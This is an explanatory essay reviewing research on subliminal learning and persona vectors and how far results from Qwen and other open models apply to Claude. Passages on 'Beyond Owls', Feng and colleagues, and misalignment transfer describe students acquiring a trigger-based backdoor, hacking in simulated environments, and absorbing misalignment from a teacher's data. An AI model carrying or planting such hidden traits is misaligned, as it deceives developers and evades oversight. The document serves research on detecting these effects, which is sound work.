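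Outsiders could only read Anthropic's description of the emotion experiments and try to replicate them on another model, such as Llama. A successful replication would make the general method look more credible, but a failed one would neither confirm nor refute the original result, because Llama might differ from Claude.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the only language model in the subliminal learning study on which a newcomer can still rerun the full experiment. That is a good reason to use open-weight models in research that outsiders are supposed to check, even when a company is willing to study its own model. Researchers can still use closed models too. For example, a team can develop an experiment on an open-weight model and then try it on a commercial one, as Wen and colleagues did with Llama and Claude.

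## External validity: what the results say about Claude and other models

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for models and training methods other than those tested. Claude belongs to a different model family from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and is probably much larger. Anthropic trains it with its own methods, and most people use it inside a product with its own system prompt and safeguards. A result might hold despite one of these differences but fail because of another.

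The evidence needed also depends on the claim. Researchers need only one model and a good control to show that a language model *can* acquire a trait from lists of numbers, and Cloud and colleagues had both. Showing that models *usually* do so would require many models, traits and training procedures, chosen without regard to the result. A claim about Claude requires either a test on Claude or a good reason to think Claude resembles the tested models in whatever produces the effect.

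### Does subliminal learning depend on LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. If they were right, a company that trains all of a model's parameters would have little reason to worry about it.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 3 4B. For each dataset, a teacher with a system prompt about its favorite animal wrote 10,000 valid lists of numbers. Most experiments used six such datasets with different random seeds. They asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how many of the 5,000 answers contained the animal's name. They ran about 10,000 experiments in all. The table shows some of the results for Qwen.

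| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% |

The effect rises with LoRA rank and then falls, though the best rank depends on the animal. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. In their Qwen experiments, Cloud and colleagues used rank 8, which works better for cats than for wolves. This may partly explain why so few animal preferences transferred.

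The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. Qwen's default system prompt introduces it as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The 50.4% rate for wolves at rank 32 comes from students that had this prompt in both training and testing. When the researchers tested the same students with an empty system prompt, the rate fell to 12.9%. The small remaining difference from the 8.9% baseline may be unrelated to the wolf data, because the rate with an empty prompt stayed between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank.

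Nief and colleagues traced this to particular words. Most of the effect returned when they switched on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it nearly vanished when they switched the addition on everywhere except that word. Training had apparently tied the preference to a word that appeared in every training example.

In another test, the researchers replaced the default prompt with one that introduced the model as Claude, created by Anthropic. The best result for wolves rose to 75.8%, while the rate for cats never exceeded 2.6%. The model was still Qwen, so this is evidence about how a name in a prompt affects Qwen, not about Claude.

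### What changed when others tuned the training

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a problem with Nief and colleagues' comparison between ranks, because it used a single learning rate of 0.0002 for all of them. The LoRA addition BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column of B and one row of A. A training step moves every piece by roughly the same amount, so at a shared learning rate a model with two pieces changes much less than one with 64. Low ranks therefore need a higher learning rate.

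When Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect no longer rose and then fell as rank increased, and it was strongest at the lowest ranks. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat in 87% of its answers with rank 1 and in 3% with full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning needed more data. With 500,000 different lists, it also produced a strong preference for cats, and a preference for dogs appeared with a million. At high ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes over 25,800, so repeating a small dataset did not substitute for having more lists.

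Feng and colleagues also produced the effect at high ranks by adding a penalty for large changes to the model. In one comparison at rank 128 with 10,000 lists, the penalty raised the rate at which the student named the cat from zero to about 80%. They suggest that a student with many free parameters and little data can memorize the lists one by one, and that a constraint makes this harder and favors a simple change that accounts for all the lists at once, such as the teacher's preference. If so, LoRA would be one constraint among several, and a larger dataset would have a similar effect because it gives the student more to memorize.

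Other researchers have found the effect without LoRA. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced it by training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open model. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher a preference by adding a vector to its activations instead of using a system prompt. The student still picked up the preference through full fine-tuning on only 10,000 lists.

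The theorem about a shared starting point applies to ordinary training steps and does not assume LoRA, which is another reason to doubt the title *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In the small digit classifier, LoRA of very low rank weakened the effect. Feng and colleagues found that students' accuracy rose up to a rank of about 16, perhaps because telling ten digits apart takes about that many independent changes. Students trained with full fine-tuning also learned the digits if they had enough noise images. The theorem and these results show that LoRA is not the cause of subliminal learning in general. They do not contradict what Nief and colleagues measured with 10,000 lists and full fine-tuning, since the theorem does not give the size of the effect after hundreds of steps.

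Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that transferred the trait most strongly, after excluding students that no longer wrote coherent text. This is a sensible way to find out whether the effect can occur, but it exaggerates how often a developer would see it by accident. They also tried choosing the rate at which the student best predicted lists it had not trained on, which is closer to ordinary practice. Preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank.

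For Claude, these results mean that full fine-tuning is not a reliable protection. A company that trained all of a model's parameters on answers from a biased teacher might see no effect with a few thousand answers and a strong effect with half a million. But neither Nief and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues tested the reinforcement learning that Wen and colleagues described for Claude, which works differently from imitating a teacher's text.

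### Misalignment and other traits

Nief and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and bands, but not misalignment, the trait that made subliminal learning a safety concern. Their paper therefore does not show that misalignment transfers only with LoRA.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) did test misalignment. It compared ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers with two kinds of distillation, in which the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next tokens. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Misalignment transferred under all three methods, but ordinary fine-tuning had a weaker effect than distillation on the teacher's full set of probabilities. This seems plausible, because a written answer gives the student only one token at each position instead of the teacher's probabilities for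 every possible token.

*Beyond Owls* (2026), whose authors include three members of the original team, extended the effect to more complex behavior. Student models became better at counting letters, acquired a backdoor (a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger), and became more likely to hack in a simulated environment. The researchers call this an existence proof and warn that the effect is "sensitive to the precise setup".

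Feng and colleagues repeated two of these experiments. In the backdoor test, the teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Students picked up this behavior most strongly at LoRA ranks 3 to 8 and did not pick it up under full fine-tuning at any learning rate. In the counting test, full fine-tuning improved students about half as much as LoRA did. A developer therefore can't assume that a result about cats holds for a backdoor, even on a similar model.

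Transfer also varies a great deal between animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task. When the task was to summarize text, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100%, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer. Some apparent failures depend on the training settings. Cloud and colleagues had found no transfer for kangaroos in Qwen, and Blank and colleagues had found none for rabbits or frogs. Feng and colleagues got all three to transfer strongly at rank 1 with a higher learning rate, but could not get leopards to transfer reliably.

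### Other families and larger models

Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning in Gemma 3 but almost none in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Morgulis and Hewitt tried the standard procedure, with a system prompt for the teacher, on Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, and only Qwen showed a clear effect. A researcher who had started with Llama might have concluded that the effect didn't exist.

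The failures do not show that these models are immune. For each model, Morgulis and Hewitt next trained a vector that made it name a particular animal, and added the vector to the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote its numbers. Students in all four families acquired the preference. The vectors could also raise the probability that students assigned to whole phrases such as "AI is superior to humans", though it remained low.

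*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) produced the effect in Llama 3 models by changing only how the student was trained. One of the two changes that worked was using the same long system prompt for training and testing. This fits what Nief and colleagues found about the word "Qwen". The standard procedure may work well on Qwen partly because Qwen's default system prompt puts a suitable word into every example.

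Researchers have found the effect in Pythia-160M and in the full GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI does not disclose. There is no sign that it disappears above a certain model size. But the procedures differed too much for these results to show a trend with size, and a larger Claude model could be more or less susceptible than GPT-4.1.

### Transfer from one family to another

Cloud and colleagues wrote in their announcement that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. If so, Claude could not subliminally acquire the traits of another company's model by being trained on its text. Later experiments show that the shared-base requirement is slightly too strong.

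Tang, Anand and Paulo used families of small models whose developers had varied one part of the training at a time. Some pairs differed only in the order of their training text, and others only in their random starting parameters. For each pairing, the researchers counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
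|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the bottom rows contain far more successes than chance would produce, but the typical effect between different models is a small fraction of the effect within one model. The theorem allows for an effect between different models, because it shows that a shared starting point is enough to push the student toward the teacher, not that it is necessary.

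Feng and colleagues found the same difference in larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen students named the cat in 57% to 80% of their answers. The Llama students' rate rose from zero in 1,000 answers before training to only a few percent. The team ran each setting only once with a million lists, but two runs with 200,000 lists gave a similar result.

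Ordinary text is more likely to pass a preference between model families. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday instructions while favoring Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They removed answers that matched any of about a hundred keyword patterns for the subject. GPT-5-mini then rated each remaining answer three times for hidden favor, and the researchers discarded any answer that scored above zero even once. Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and two Gemma models still came to favor the subject after training on the rest. Qwen3 seemed as susceptible as the Gemma model that had written the data.

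The researchers concede that this "isn't strictly subliminal", because the answers are still associated with the subject. When asked for a color that describes joy, the Catholic teacher answered gold and the British one answered cornflower blue. Some students also acquired a related preference, such as for Lenin instead of Stalin, which suggests that they were learning from the meaning of the answers. One commenter proposed calling the effect "subtle generalization" and keeping the name "subliminal learning" for effects that depend on a shared model.

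Feng and colleagues looked for these associations in a related dataset about Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a stricter judge, students at rank 1 named Catholicism about half as often. The remaining effect could come from hints that this judge also missed.

A Qwen teacher's numbers would probably have little effect on Claude, but its essays and advice might have more. Claude understands ordinary associations at least as well as a 14-billion-parameter model does, so it could presumably learn from the same hints. This is an inference, since the experiment did not include a Claude student.

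### Does the mechanism exist in Claude?

If researchers understood why subliminal learning happens, they could look for the cause in Claude without repeating every experiment. Of the three main explanations, some have stronger evidence than others.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues explain why tokens such as "owl" and "087" are entangled. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its activations have only a few thousand numbers at each position, so it cannot give every token its own independent direction. A teacher that loves owls therefore writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" also becomes more likely to say "owl".

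They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B without any training. When they told the model in its system prompt that it loved the number 23, its probability of choosing the cat rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning. The entangled numbers also appeared more often than expected in the original team's datasets for most animals.

Rare tokens such as "087" seem to be only part of the explanation. If they alone carried the preference, preventing the teacher from using improbable tokens should stop the transfer. In a further test on GPT-4.1 nano, this only reduced the owl preference from 60% to about 28%. Blank and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues later found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, that the effect persists when students train only on tokens that are not entangled.

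Schrodi and colleagues instead emphasize divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different biases would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that excluding these tokens from training eliminates the effect. This is good evidence about which parts of the data carry the preference, but it doesn't explain how a different number changes the student's favorite animal.

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns the teacher's vector. They measured how closely the average change in the student's activations aligned with that vector, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity rose steadily during training, but stayed around 0.1 for a control student. When they reset the student's activations along its learned direction to their original values, the student lost more than half of its trait-related behavior. The remaining behavior may depend on something their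 single vector does not capture.

Tang, Anand and Paulo found that simple counts can also carry a preference. They trained students on random numbers, drawn to match only how often a biased teacher began an answer with each number. Pythia-160M students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and students based on four OLMo models with about a billion parameters acquired 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect in instruction-trained models, so preferences may pass through numbers differently in different models.

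These explanations rely on general features of language models, such as directions in their activations that affect many outputs at once. Anthropic's steering experiments show that Claude has such directions, so a Claude student could plausibly acquire preferences from a Claude teacher with the same base. However, the explanations also imply that the details are specific to each model. In Claude, "087" may have nothing to do with owls, and studying Qwen would not reveal which numbers do.

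### Persona vectors in other models

Researchers have already used the extraction method on several Qwen and Llama models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

Research on subliminal learning also incidentally supports the method. Blank and colleagues used a similar subtraction to compute vectors for animal preferences in Qwen, Llama and OLMo. In all three, the animals whose vectors could steer the model were generally the ones that student models learned to prefer from training on numbers.

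The vectors for four of the animals had no effect in Qwen. The calculation subtracts one average from another, so it produces a vector whether or not that vector controls the behavior. Researchers would therefore have to check each trait separately in Claude, even though the vectors for "evil" and sycophancy worked in two other model families.

The evidence is weaker for preventative steering. Tang, Murillo and colleagues found that its effects on traits and on compliance with harmful requests differed between Qwen and Llama. A developer could reasonably expect Claude to have usable persona vectors, but could not assume that a steering strength chosen for Qwen would be safe or effective in Claude.

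### Evidence from Claude itself

Some of the evidence on persona vectors now comes from Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors, and Anthropic's staff steered early versions of Claude Mythos Preview with personality vectors.

The results on Claude are direct evidence that it has vectors of this kind, so nobody has to infer this from Qwen. They also cover models that differ from Qwen in size and training method, since Anthropic trained the Claude models for commercial use. They do not cover preventative steering or the search for harmful training data.

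There is no comparable evidence for subliminal learning. The studies by Nief, Feng, Blank, Morgulis and Tang, each with colleagues, all used open-weight models as students. The closest evidence comes from GPT-4.1, which, like Claude, is a large commercial model trained extensively as an assistant. Whatever the team's reasons for using OpenAI's models, one scientific advantage was that a study on Qwen alone would have left open whether subliminal learning occurs only in small models.

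### From a model to a product

A commercial product differs from a fine-tuned student in a laboratory in ways that usually weaken the effect. In the number experiments, the student trains only on one teacher's lists. A company normally mixes data from many sources, and Feng and colleagues found that adding clean answers weakened the transfer of a preference through ordinary text. A company may also train the model further, or give it a system prompt that differs from the one in the training data. Nief and colleagues found that changing the system prompt was often enough to hide the preference.

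A preference that has been hidden but not removed could return, however, if a customer happened to restore the original prompt. A company could also miss it by asking only a direct question. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favorite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal when writing about everyday subjects.

A trait can also spread to other parts of a product. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used lists of numbers to train student models that handle both text and images. When they then used a student to interpret prompts for an image generator, the generator produced the teacher's preferred animal more often than it did with the original model. A preference for a color or an artistic style did not carry over in this way.

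The published experiments on subliminal learning do not estimate the risk in any particular product. Anthropic could estimate it for Claude only by testing with its own data mixture, training methods and system prompts.

### How much can substitute models tell us about Claude?

A skeptic might argue that the experiments provide little evidence about Claude because they measured other companies' models, which differ from Claude in ways that outsiders cannot inspect and that affect the results.

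Both 2025 studies measured other developers' models, not Claude. Anthropic has since applied persona vectors to Claude, so the doubt about whether results from that technique apply to Claude now concerns only the uses that Anthropic has not reported.

Claude's differences from Qwen matter only if they affect the result. Its different developer, name and writing style wouldn't obviously prevent a student from imitating a teacher's activations. Differences in training could matter more. Anthropic may have given Claude a character that is unusually hard to change, or Claude's training data may have produced different entanglements. A skeptic doesn't need to show which of these is true, because the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to apply a number from Qwen to Claude.

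The evidence that results depend on such differences is strong for subliminal learning. With the standard procedure, it appeared in Qwen and Gemma but hardly at all in Llama. Within Qwen, the wolf preference ranged from 1% to 50% when only the LoRA rank changed. The evidence is weaker for the basic steering technique in persona vectors, which has worked in every model family discussed here, though not for every trait.

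The argument is therefore a valid objection to precise claims about Claude. Nobody can infer from the Qwen results that a Claude student would name the cat 87% of the time, or that 10,000 examples would be too few to affect it. But the experiments may still be evidence about whether the effect could occur in Claude.

One reply is that evidence from several model families makes up for the lack of evidence from Claude. An effect found only in Qwen might come from a peculiarity of Alibaba's data, but that becomes much less likely once researchers have also found the effect in Gemma, OLMo, Pythia and GPT-4.1. The theorem adds support because it applies to any developer's model that satisfies its assumptions.

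The same four model families support very different predictions about Claude, depending on whether the procedure is typical or one that researchers designed to be effective. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success in a new case as (s + 1)/(n + 2), after s successes in n earlier cases. Morgulis and Hewitt's standard procedure worked on one of four families, which gives (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 33%, for a fifth family such as Claude. Their steered teachers worked on all four, which gives 5/6, or about 83%.

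The rule also assumes that the new model is like another draw from the same group. Those four were small open-weight models, and adding a fifth or sixth would help little, because agreement among small models cannot show what happens when a model is large or has had extensive safety training. GPT-4.1 provides some of the missing evidence, but it represents only one model family, and OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure is secret.

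Results from other model families are also better at raising a concern about Claude than at ruling one out. The positive results give Anthropic good reason to check its training data for subliminal effects. Negative results from every other family would have given it much less reason to think Claude was safe, because Llama's negative results became positive when researchers changed the procedure.

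The case for applying these results to Claude is weakest for misalignment. There is little reason to expect Claude to resist a preference for owls more than GPT-4.1 did, because that preference doesn't conflict with anything in a model's training. But misaligned behavior directly conflicts with the character that Anthropic tries to give Claude. That training might block the trait, weaken it, or merely make it harder to detect, and experiments on Qwen and GPT-4.1 cannot show which.
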